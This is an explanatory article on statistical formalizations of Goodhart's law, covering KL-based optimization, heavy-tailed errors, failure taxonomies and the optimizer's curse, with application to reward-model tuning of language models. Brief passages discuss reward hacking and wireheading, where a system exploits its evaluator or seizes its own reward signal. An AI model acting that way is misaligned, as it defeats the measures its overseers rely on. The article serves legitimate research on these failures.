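# Statistical formalizations of Goodhart's law: when does optimizing a proxy turn catastrophic?

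## What has to be specified before Goodhart's law becomes a statistical claim?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a school district pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, lessons focus more on the test, and the scores become a worse guide to what the pupils have learned. The same thing can happen wherever someone optimizes a measurable stand-in for what they want. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the law to describe systems that score well on an imperfect measure of good behavior while behaving badly. The law has been an informal saying for most of its history, but several groups have recently tried to state it mathematically, partly in the hope of predicting when optimizing a flawed measure will only waste some effort and when it will do real damage.

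### From monetary policy to a general saying

The law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting money) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then a monetary economist at the Bank of England (LSE, 2024), proposed at a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse" once they put pressure on it in order to control something (Goodhart, 1975, *Problems of monetary management*).

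In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also described two ways a target can spoil the relationship it is based on. The people being controlled change their behavior to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to report success, may change their own behavior or overlook manipulation.

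Others were working on similar ideas at the time. The economist Robert Lucas argued that past data can mislead about the effects of a new policy, because the relationships in a forecasting model reflect how people make decisions, and people decide differently when the policy changes. The social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

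The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits in British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, gives this version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin.

None of these statements is precise enough to test. They leave open how much pressure it takes, what counts as a collapse, and whether the thing people cared about ends up better or worse than before. Most of the statistical work also begins with a large simplification, which is that nobody reacts. Someone selects from a fixed population of options according to a measure, and the question is what that selection does to the quantity they actually want. This leaves out the responses that Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell had in mind and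 keeps only the part of the law that selection can produce by itself. (Of the four categories into which later writers divide the law, regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, the first two need nothing more than selection.)

### Goal, proxy, error and base distribution

A formal version of Goodhart's law starts with a set of options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives research papers, strategic plans and the weights of a neural network as examples. Each option has a goal value V and a proxy value U. People want V to be high but may be unable to compute or even describe it, while U is something they can measure and act on. For example, a university may want good scientists (V) and end up counting citations (U). The error is X = U − V. Papers often write G for the goal, M for the proxy and ξ for the error.

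Writing a proxy U as V + X, where V is the true value, assumes nothing, because the error X is defined as U − V. The substance comes from the assumptions made about X. The most common is that X is independent of V, so knowing how good an option is gives no information about the proxy's error. Independence makes the mathematics much easier, but it is a doubtful assumption. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) need it for several of the theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and concede that real errors seem to violate it.

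The options also need probabilities. The base distribution describes what one would get without optimization, and the average of V under it is the baseline. This distribution can be complex. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention the neural networks produced by about 100,000 steps of training from random starting points.

Familiar statements about the quality of a measure describe this base distribution. Suppose the error is independent of the goal, and let ε be the standard deviation of X divided by that of V. The correlation between U and V is then 1/√(1 + ε²). If the error varies half as much as the goal, the correlation is 0.89, which most people would call a good measure. But that figure mostly reflects typical options, and optimization moves away from them, so a high initial correlation is compatible with very different results as optimization proceeds.

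Much of the recent work is meant to apply to tuning language models on human feedback. Developers start with a model that can already produce text, which supplies the base distribution. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers then commonly fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and infer a numerical score, U, from it (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*). Finally, they tune the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. V is how good an output really is. It cannot be measured directly, so experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place. Some error in U is unavoidable, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to insufficient data, human biases and other factors.

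### Three ways to optimize, and what they cost

"Optimizing the proxy" can mean several things, and comparing them requires a common measure of optimization pressure. Researchers usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If Q is the base distribution and P is the distribution after optimization, the KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over options drawn from P. It is zero when optimization has not changed the distribution, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

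The simplest model of optimization is threshold selection, which discards every option with a proxy value below some level t and draws at random from the rest. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that takes any action it finds acceptable. If a fraction α of the base distribution survives, each surviving option becomes 1/α times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is exactly log(1/α). Keeping the top 1% gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

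Best-of-n means drawing n options from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. An option's rank q is the share of the base distribution that it beats on the proxy. Under the base distribution, all ranks are equally likely. The best of n draws has rank q with density n·q^(n−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-n makes that option more likely. The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average of the log of this factor over best-of-n draws. That average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log q, which is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If several options can tie on the proxy, the divergence is lower, so the formula is an upper limit in general. For n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats, about 1 nat less than keeping only the top 1%. The divergence is lower because best-of-100 is a looser filter, since about 37% of the time none of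 the hundred draws falls in the top 1%.

Exponential tilting keeps every option but multiplies its base probability by exp(U/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A small β means strong optimization. The resulting distribution maximizes the average of U minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is the objective developers set when they tune on human feedback. Actual training may not reach this distribution, and Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on how the training unfolds.

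If the proxy is normally distributed, tilting shifts the whole distribution up by s standard deviations and produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. For this case, the table lists the average proxy value that each of the three methods reaches at the same KL divergence, in standard deviations above the base average.

| KL divergence | Tilting | Best-of-n | Threshold selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 nats | 1.67 | 1.54 (n = 10) | 1.28 (keeps 25%) |
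| 3.62 nats | 2.69 | 2.51 (n = 100) | 2.31 (keeps 2.7%) |
| 5.91 nats | 3.44 | 3.24 (n = 1,000) | 3.08 (keeps 0.27%) |

Tilting yields the highest average proxy value that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. The gaps between methods are modest, and they shrink in relative terms as optimization pressure grows, so with a normal proxy a result about one method is a fair guide to the others. The table also shows that KL divergence grows slowly with the number of draws, rising by about four and a half nats when the draws increase a hundredfold.

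### Light and heavy tails

The comparison is less reassuring for other distributions because of their tails. A distribution's tail describes how fast the chance of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. The tail is light if this chance falls at least as fast as some exponential, e^(−cx) with c > 0, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every such exponential. Kwa and colleagues formally define X as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t.

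A standard normal distribution and an exponential distribution with mean 1 both have light tails. A power law for which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1) has a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding 5 is about 3 in 10 million for the normal, 0.7% for the exponential and 0.8% for the power law. The exponential and the power law are almost the same at 5, but the chance of exceeding 20 is 2 in a billion for the exponential and 1 in 8,000 for the power law. Telling these two apart from data therefore requires observations far from the center, where there are few.

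The distributions also differ in how far a draw that has already passed x overshoots it on average. For the normal distribution, the overshoot shrinks as x grows, from about 0.1 at x = 10 to 0.05 at x = 20. For the exponential, it is always 1, because the distribution is "memoryless", meaning that the overshoot has the same distribution whatever x is. For the power law, the overshoot grows in proportion to x, from 5 at x = 10 to 10 at x = 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the last two properties to explain their results for exponential and power-law errors.

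These differences affect how to interpret an extreme total. Suppose that two independent draws from the same distribution add up to 20. If the distribution is normal, both draws are most likely near 10. If it is exponential, every split between them is equally likely. If it is the power law, one draw is probably close to the minimum of 1 and the other close to 19. Since the proxy is itself a sum, V + X, the tail of X strongly affects whether a very high proxy value is evidence of a very good option or only of a very large error.

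Some theorems require a distribution to be subexponential, which is a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. A distribution is subexponential if, for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does. This means a large sum usually comes from one large draw. Power-law and lognormal distributions are subexponential. Confusingly, statisticians also use "sub-exponential" for a class of light-tailed distributions.

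Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed errors. A language model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many texts, so the reward model's scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This is reasonable, but applying the definition takes some judgment.

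Heavy tails also complicate the comparison between optimization methods. If U has a heavy upper tail with no maximum, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. Threshold selection and best-of-n are still well defined, but the KL divergence no longer limits how far the average proxy value can rise.

### What counts as failure

The remaining choice is a criterion of failure. As pressure on the proxy grows, the average of V can end up in one of five places:

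1. Less gain than promised: V keeps rising, but by less than U.
2. Plateau: V levels off somewhere above the baseline.
3. Return to baseline: strong selection achieves no more than a random draw from the base distribution.
4. Harm: V ends below the baseline.
5. Unbounded harm: V falls without limit.

The path V takes as pressure increases matters as well as where it ends. Some curves have a turning point, a level of pressure beyond which V falls while U still rises. V can pass this point and still finish well above the baseline, so a falling V is not necessarily harm in the sense used here. Most of the theorems also concern the limit of infinite pressure, and real optimizers stop far short of that. For example, best-of-n with a million draws reaches a KL divergence of only 12.8 nats from the baseline distribution.

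Different papers use overlapping names for these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduced "weak", "strong" and "infinite" versions of the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefined "weak" and "strong" and added "benign". The table shows roughly how the terms correspond.

| Outcome for V | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues |
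|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less gain than promised | weak, if the correlation fades | benign, if the correlation fades | no special term | no special term |
| Plateau | weak | weak | no special term | no special term |
| Return to baseline | strong, if V fell on the way | weak | catastrophic | not catastrophic |
| Harm | strong | weak, or strong if V sinks to its lowest possible value | no special term | catastrophic, if below a safety threshold |
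| Unbounded harm | infinite | strong | no special term | impossible, since rewards are bounded |

The first two columns differ because they use different quantities. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look mainly at the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest proxy values. They call the law weak when that correlation is near zero, strong when it is negative, and infinite when the average of V goes to minus infinity. Correlation is an awkward measure here because it can approach zero while selection keeps raising the average V. For example, let V and X be independent with the same normal distribution. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 over the whole base distribution and 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy value, and it approaches zero as selection tightens. But the average V in that top 1% is 1.9 standard deviations above the baseline, and it rises without limit as selection tightens.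 Part of the fall in correlation comes from restricting U to a narrow range.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the proxy becomes less informative but V still approaches its maximum. Their other two terms describe only the average of V. "Weak" means that this average stays below some level short of the maximum, and "strong" means that it approaches the lowest value V can take. Taken literally, these definitions make every strong case also weak.

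The change of definition can change an example's label. When V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that V first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to one half, its average without optimization. They call this case strong and describe further optimization as harmful because V is falling. It is harmful only compared with stopping earlier, since V never ends up below its average without optimization. Under the later definitions, the example is only weak because one half is not the lowest possible value.

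"Catastrophic" needs the most careful definition. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that an optimizer can drive the proxy arbitrarily high while achieving no more V than the base model did. The optimization is then wasted, but it leaves people where they started. Marklund and colleagues require a worse outcome, which they define using two reference points. The first is the best average result available to a policy that contains no information about its environment or its designer's wishes. They compare this to a utility company running its power grid as it does now while a capable coding agent does nothing. The second is the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be far worse. They call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two points, so a system that returned exactly to the first would not qualify.

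## What do the four categories say, and how formal are they?

Proxies can fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a forum post that optimization breaks proxies through at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim helped turn the post into a more detailed paper, which Garrabrant announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

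*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its basic model, a "regulator" (whoever is optimizing) selects using a threshold.

### Regressional: the proxy contains noise

Anyone who selects for a high U also selects for a high error X. The paper's formula is U = V + normal(μ, σ²), so the error is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The mean shifts every score equally, so only the variance affects which options are selected. An option with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so its V will predictably be less impressive than its U. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get better players than a random draw would, but not the best ones. The failed assumption is that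 the proxy has no noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

It may also be the easiest kind to handle. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest using Bayes' rule to estimate V from U, which pulls extreme scores back toward typical values. This removes the predictable disappointment. The correction adds no information, so it usually doesn't find better options, but they give an example in which it does. Let V have a standard normal distribution and let the error be either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 11 almost certainly means that V is 1, and a score of −8 that V is 2. Someone who takes the highest of 100 raw scores is choosing among only the 50 or so options with an error of +10, and gets an average V of about 2.2. Someone who corrects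 the scores first chooses among all 100 and gets about 2.5.

Demski and Garrabrant caution that the Bayesian calculation often takes too much computation to carry out, and that its result is trustworthy only if the possibilities considered at the start include the true one.

### Extremal: the relationship changes at high values

Extremal failures occur when selection leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the relationship between U and V. They violate the assumption that one stable relationship holds over the whole range. The paper divides this category in two.

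In "model insufficiency", a single relationship does hold everywhere, but people have learned only an approximation to it. Suppose U has a standard normal distribution and V equals U − 0.1U² plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a random sample, the curved term accounts for only about 1% of the variation in V, so a straight line looks adequate. But the average V peaks at U = 5, which only one random draw in 3.5 million exceeds, and options with U above about 10 are on average worse than the baseline. The paper gives the formula U = V + G′ for this case but never defines G′. The surrounding text suggests that G′ is an error that is small in the familiar range and larger elsewhere. Since any proxy equals the goal plus some error, the formula adds nothing to the verbal description.

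In a "change in regime", the relationship between proxy and goal is different at high values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which changes how its readings relate to wind damage. The formula is V = U + x up to a threshold a, and V = U + y above it. This is the paper's only formula with a threshold at which failure starts, but the paper gives no method for finding a. If x and y are constants, the failure is mild, because V drops once at the threshold and then rises with U again. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −3, V falls from 10 to 7 but is back at 10 by the time U reaches 13. For V to keep falling, y would have to fall faster than U rises.

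Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior can change sharply and weak optimization may give no warning. Bayesian estimates would help here too, in principle, but strong optimization finds proposals that look good under the very assumptions used to judge them. They doubt that anyone's assumptions, including a human's, can be trusted under those conditions.

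### Causal: association taken for cause

So far the regulator has only chosen among existing options. Causal failures arise when the regulator intervenes to raise U. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. This violates the assumption that whatever raises U will also raise V.

The paper uses diagrams and short verbal models here instead of equations, and lists three kinds of intervention:

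- **Shared cause:** The regulator changes something that influences both U and V. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils may do better on two related tests, but their scores on one become a worse guide to their scores on the other.
- **Intermediary:** The regulator fixes a variable that lies on the causal path from V to U. U may rise, but it no longer carries information about V.
- **Metric manipulation:** The regulator sets U directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades.

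Manheim and Garrabrant point out that all of this can happen even when people understand the effects of their actions. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy place may know that windmills slow the wind, but the old relationship between location and wind speed still no longer holds.

They treat a mistaken causal model as a different problem if the regulator only selects among options. In one of their models, U and V each equal a shared cause plus independent noise. If the cause and both noise terms have a variance of 1, options with a U 4 above the mean have a V 2 above the mean on average, so selecting on U works reasonably well, but forcing U up by 4 would not change V.

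### Adversarial: someone responds to the measure

The last category drops the assumption that nobody reacts to being measured. It includes two groups of cases.

In "adversarial misalignment", an agent with its own goal, W, exploits the fact that the regulator will select on U. In the paper's example, which it names after Donald Campbell, the regulator uses U = V + X and the agent selects for a high W · X. The regulator then keeps options with a high U, which tend to have a large positive X. Among these, a high W · X usually means a high W, so the regulator's selection serves the agent. The paper states that W and W · X are uncorrelated before the regulator selects if X is normally distributed. When X is independent of W, this is true only if X also has a mean of zero.

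In "cobra effects", the regulator changes what the agent wants by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Formally, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus U. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a normal cobra effect, in which the agent intervenes on something the regulator overlooked, from a non-causal one, in which the agent only applies selection pressure. They give the same formula for both, so the distinction exists only in the text.

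*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency waiting times. Some made patients queue in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% said so in a survey. Patients can misremember, so the gap alone doesn't prove gaming. Comparison with a similar survey from before the targets would have been stronger evidence.

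### Telling the categories apart

The definitions imply different tests, although the paper does not set them out.

| Category | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | V in a random sample and V among top scorers | V falls short of U by about as much as the random sample predicts |
| Extremal | V in a random sample and V among top scorers | V among top scorers departs from that prediction |
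| Causal | Options whose U someone raised at random and options left alone | V rises by less than the association between U and V predicts |
| Adversarial | U and V before and after people learn that U matters, with an uninformed group as a control | The relationship weakens only in the informed group |

These tests are hardest to use before optimization, when they would be most valuable. Detecting an extremal failure requires measurements of V at high values of U, which people often have only after optimizing that far. Experimenters can use random assignment earlier, but the result depends on how they raise U. For example, tutoring and altering answer sheets both raise test scores, but only tutoring is likely to improve what pupils know.

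Measuring how V changes as optimization increases is not enough either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) expect causal failures to look much like regressional ones in their experiments on reward models.

Some cases fit several categories even when the facts are clear. Thomas and Uminsky report that teachers and principals in several US states altered pupils' test scores. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the same act with the same effect on scores is causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates.

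The forum post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a less clear-cut example, in which people use agreement as a proxy for good reasoning. A manager may notice that others agree more with powerful people, and so seek power. The post's author first classified this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The author also suspected that regressional and extremal failures might differ only in degree, but kept the distinction because the two call for different practical warnings.

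Later papers also use the labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes regressional failure as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum", which fits the extremal definition at least as well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the taxonomy as separating benign drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. Extremal failure doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it can be severe even when no one is seeking out the gap.

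### Is the list complete?

Garrabrant allowed for more categories by writing "at least four". In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) claimed without proof that a list of four single-agent failures was complete: regressional, two kinds of extremal, and causal. The list omits adversarial failure because Manheim treats it as one agent triggering another's single-agent failures, by accident or on purpose. On this view, "adversarial" describes who causes a failure rather than how it happens, which would explain why it overlaps with the other categories.

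*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, another forum post, raises a related objection. Three of the categories have roughly statistical definitions, while the adversarial one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are exclusive or exhaustive. The post also argues for removing the regressional category. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but it is no worse at the top of the range than elsewhere. This objection is fair if Goodhart's law means that a measure gets worse, but weaker if it means that V turns out lower than expected from U.

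Demski and Garrabrant were unsure whether wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, is extremal, causal, a fifth type or something else. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) divides failures into two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", an agent moves effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation measures. In the "Campbell regime", the agent makes its work harder to evaluate. The paper's results about the Campbell regime are only conjectures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts failures by what a system exploits, such as superficial features of an answer or weaknesses in the evaluator.

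In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes an alternative that aims to cover every mistake a causal diagram linking an intervention, a target and a measurement can represent. Someone can be wrong about which variables affect which, the form of those effects, or the distribution of the random components. Causal failure is an error of the first kind, and extremal failure is an error of the second. But classifying a failure requires knowing the correct diagram, and anyone who had known the diagram could have avoided the mistake.

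### What can anyone estimate?

The categories supply few numbers. One can estimate the variance of regressional noise from a sample with accurate measurements of V, and the effect of an intervention from a randomized experiment. The threshold a has no estimator, and the adversarial formulas do not give the size of the loss in V. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization becomes more powerful, but they give no scale for that power. The order also doesn't fit human institutions well, since hospitals gamed a waiting-time target without an especially powerful optimizer.

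Demski and Garrabrant do discuss one method with a numerical guarantee, quantilization, which does not depend on the taxonomy. It draws at random from the top fraction f of a trusted base distribution, ranked by the proxy. If the average size of the error in the base distribution is at most c, the proxy overestimates V by at most c/f on average. The worst case is that all of the error lies among the options kept. With an average error of 0.1, keeping the top 1% limits the expected overestimate to 10. It is hard to find a trustworthy distribution and a reliable value for c.

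The categories also don't determine how bad the outcome is. Majka and El-Mhamdi say the taxonomy makes distinctions but does not fully formalize the problem. For example, the formula for the regressional category has normal noise, and if V is also normal and independent of the noise, V keeps rising with U. But the category's verbal definition covers noise of any kind, including the heavy-tailed errors that can return V to the baseline in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. The two cases differ only in the distributions of V and X.

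## When does a noisy proxy cost only efficiency?

When the goal V and the proxy's error are normal and independent, stronger selection on the proxy always raises the average V. The only harm from the noise is that some of the selection pressure goes toward error, so V rises less than the proxy does.

### The average goal follows a straight line

Let V have mean 0 and variance 1, and let X be an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². The proxy U = V + X then has variance 1 + s². To find the average V among options with a score of u, split V into a multiple of U and a remainder that is uncorrelated with U. The covariance between V and U is 1, because X is independent of V, so the right multiple is 1/(1 + s²). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This leaves

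E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²).

If the error varies as much as the goal (s² = 1), options that score 4 have an average V of 2, and options that score 8 have an average V of 4. On average, half of the score is error, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain this with a plot of V against U, on which the lines of equal probability are ellipses. When s² = 1, the average V for a given U follows a line with a slope of 0.5. This is flatter than the long axis of the ellipses, which has a slope of 0.62 and which one might expect V to follow. They conclude that such a proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed."

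The same picture explains why the option with the highest U is seldom the one with the highest V. Because an ellipse has no corner at its upper right, its rightmost point, where U is highest, lies below its top, where V is highest. In *Why the tails come apart* (2015), Gregory Lewis notes that the average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league.

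### How much pressure the noise wastes

The size of the loss in best-of-n follows from a result in *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026), a study of researchers who try many analyses and report one. Suppose someone selects on one normal quantity but cares about another, V, and the two have correlation ρ. Measured in standard deviations, the winner's V is ρ times the maximum of n standard normal draws, plus independent normal noise with variance 1 − ρ². The noise averages zero, so the average gain is ρ times what a perfect measure would achieve. The table shows this for ρ = 0.7, where the error varies slightly more than the goal.

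| Draws | Average V with a perfect measure | Average V with the proxy | Draws a perfect measure needs to match the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 4 to 5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | about 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | about 50 |

The comparison is simpler with exponential tilting. Shifting U up by k standard deviations takes k²/2 nats of KL divergence and shifts V up by ρk standard deviations. Tilting directly on V would produce the same shift in V with ρ²k²/2 nats. At a correlation of 0.7, that is 49% of the divergence needed when tilting on U, and the other 51% is wasted because U is noisy.

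These are averages, and a single winner can still be bad. The chance that its V is below the baseline is about 10% for the best of 10, 1% for the best of 100 and 0.1% for the best of 1,000. The winner is also unlikely to be the best option available. On average, about eight of 100 options are better than the winner, but its V is only 0.75 standard deviations below the best one's. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) makes the similar point that selecting the best units from noisy data looks very hard if every wrong pick counts equally, but much less hard if mistakes are weighted by the value lost.

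### Correlated errors still produce no turning point

The straight line doesn't depend on independence. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, and let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average V among options scoring above a high threshold m approaches m multiplied by

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between V and U, and the denominator is the variance of U, so the fraction is the slope of the line that gives the average V at each score. The line is exact at every score, not only extreme ones.

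Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a goal that varies more than the error (a > b). The slope is then always positive, because c is at least −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a > b. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selecting for high U lowers V from the start, and the harm grows without limit. But in this case U and V already have a correlation of −0.35 in an ordinary random sample, so anyone who checked a sample would know not to select for high U.

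When V and U are jointly normal, the sign of their correlation therefore determines whether optimizing U raises or lowers the average V, at every level of pressure. Threshold selection, best-of-n and tilting all act on V only through U, so the average V is always the slope times the average U. The average V cannot rise and then fall as pressure increases, so a turning point would show that V and U are not jointly normal. Kwa and Thomas warn against relying on the normal model by default, because its tails are much lighter than those of most real quantities and this changes the qualitative conclusions.

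The effect of the covariance depends on whether one fixes the threshold or the fraction of options kept. Majka and El-Mhamdi list positive covariance as bad for the average V, which is true at a fixed threshold if V varies more than X. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.3 lowers the slope from 0.67 to 0.62. But it also spreads the scores out, so more options pass the same threshold. If one keeps the same fraction of options instead, the gain is determined by the correlation between U and V, which rises from 0.82 to 0.90. The average V among the top 1% then increases from 2.2 to 2.4. Fixing the fraction also fixes the KL divergence, so it gives the better comparison of what a given amount of pressure achieves.

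### Why the correlation among top scorers misleads

As noted earlier, the correlation between U and V among the selected options can fade to zero while the average V rises without limit. For independent normal V and X, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the rate in their Theorem 2. When V has variance 1 and a fraction α of the options survives, the correlation approaches

1/(s√(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

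This correlation falls to zero as α shrinks, but very slowly. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 requires selecting roughly one option in 10²². The theorem covers only the correlation, so the table also gives the average V, again for an initial correlation of 0.7.

| Options kept | Correlation of U and V among them | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 0.29 | 1.9 |
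| Top one in a million | 0.18 | 3.5 |

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Selection leaves only a narrow range of scores, so differences in U explain less of the remaining variation in V. The noise around the line doesn't change. Neither does the slope, so an extra point of U predicts the same increase in V among the top scorers as anywhere else.

The difference matters if someone uses the correlation to decide when to stop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe selection as essentially fine while α is above roughly exp(−1/(2s²)). At an initial correlation of 0.7, this means keeping at least 62% of the options, which gives an average V of 0.43. Keeping only the top 1% would give an average V more than four times as high.

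Correlations within a selected group can even change sign. Among NBA players, height and offensive rating are negatively correlated, according to SCORE's statistics lesson *Berkson's Bias* (2026). Berkson's bias arises when people are selected on a combination of traits. A shorter player needs exceptional skill to reach the league, while a very tall one can get in with less, so the negative correlation among professionals is not evidence that height is a disadvantage. Range restriction alone cannot reverse the sign in the normal model, where a positive correlation shrinks but stays positive.

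### The optimizer's curse is a forecasting error

A proxy can be good enough for choosing among options and still overestimate the value of the option chosen. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. Even if each option's estimated value is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero, the highest estimate will be too high on average.

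*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate U, and let m be the option with the highest true value V. The disappointment, U_k − V_k, is at least U_m − V_k because k has the highest estimate, and U_m − V_k is at least U_m − V_m because m has the highest true value. The error in m's estimate, U_m − V_m, averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative. It is positive whenever there is some chance of picking an option worse than m. The proof does not require normal distributions.

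If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Differences between the options reduce this disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in their example of three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ and the error standard deviation are both 1, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old numbers.

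Errors that affect all options equally don't add to the average disappointment. For example, if every plan for an oil field relies on the same overestimate of how much oil there is, all the plans look too good, but their ranking doesn't change. Biau shows that when the errors have a correlation of r, the average disappointment is √(1 − r) times what it would be with uncorrelated errors. For ten equally good options and r = 0.5, it falls from 1.54 to 1.09.

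In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic, but the decision itself need not be bad. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two formally, defining regret as the best option's true value minus the chosen option's. In the earlier example with 100 options, the winning score averages 3.58 and the winner's V averages 1.76, so someone who takes the score at face value expects about 1.8 too much. The best V among the 100 averages 2.51, so regret averages only 0.75. The other 1.1 or so of the disappointment is the amount by which the winning score exceeds even the best option's V.

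Methods that correct the forecast of the winning treatment's value don't necessarily improve the choice of treatment. In simulated experiments comparing two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the one with the higher average minimized regret. For forecasting the winner's value, cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, had the least bias when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected average did best when they differed a lot. Corrections also add variance, which can leave an experimenter unable to tell whether a new treatment beats the existing one.

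### Fresh measurements help only with fresh errors

The most direct remedy is to measure the chosen option again. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that if each option has two independent unbiased estimates, choosing with the first and forecasting with the second gives an unbiased forecast. However, the choice then uses less information than it would with both estimates.

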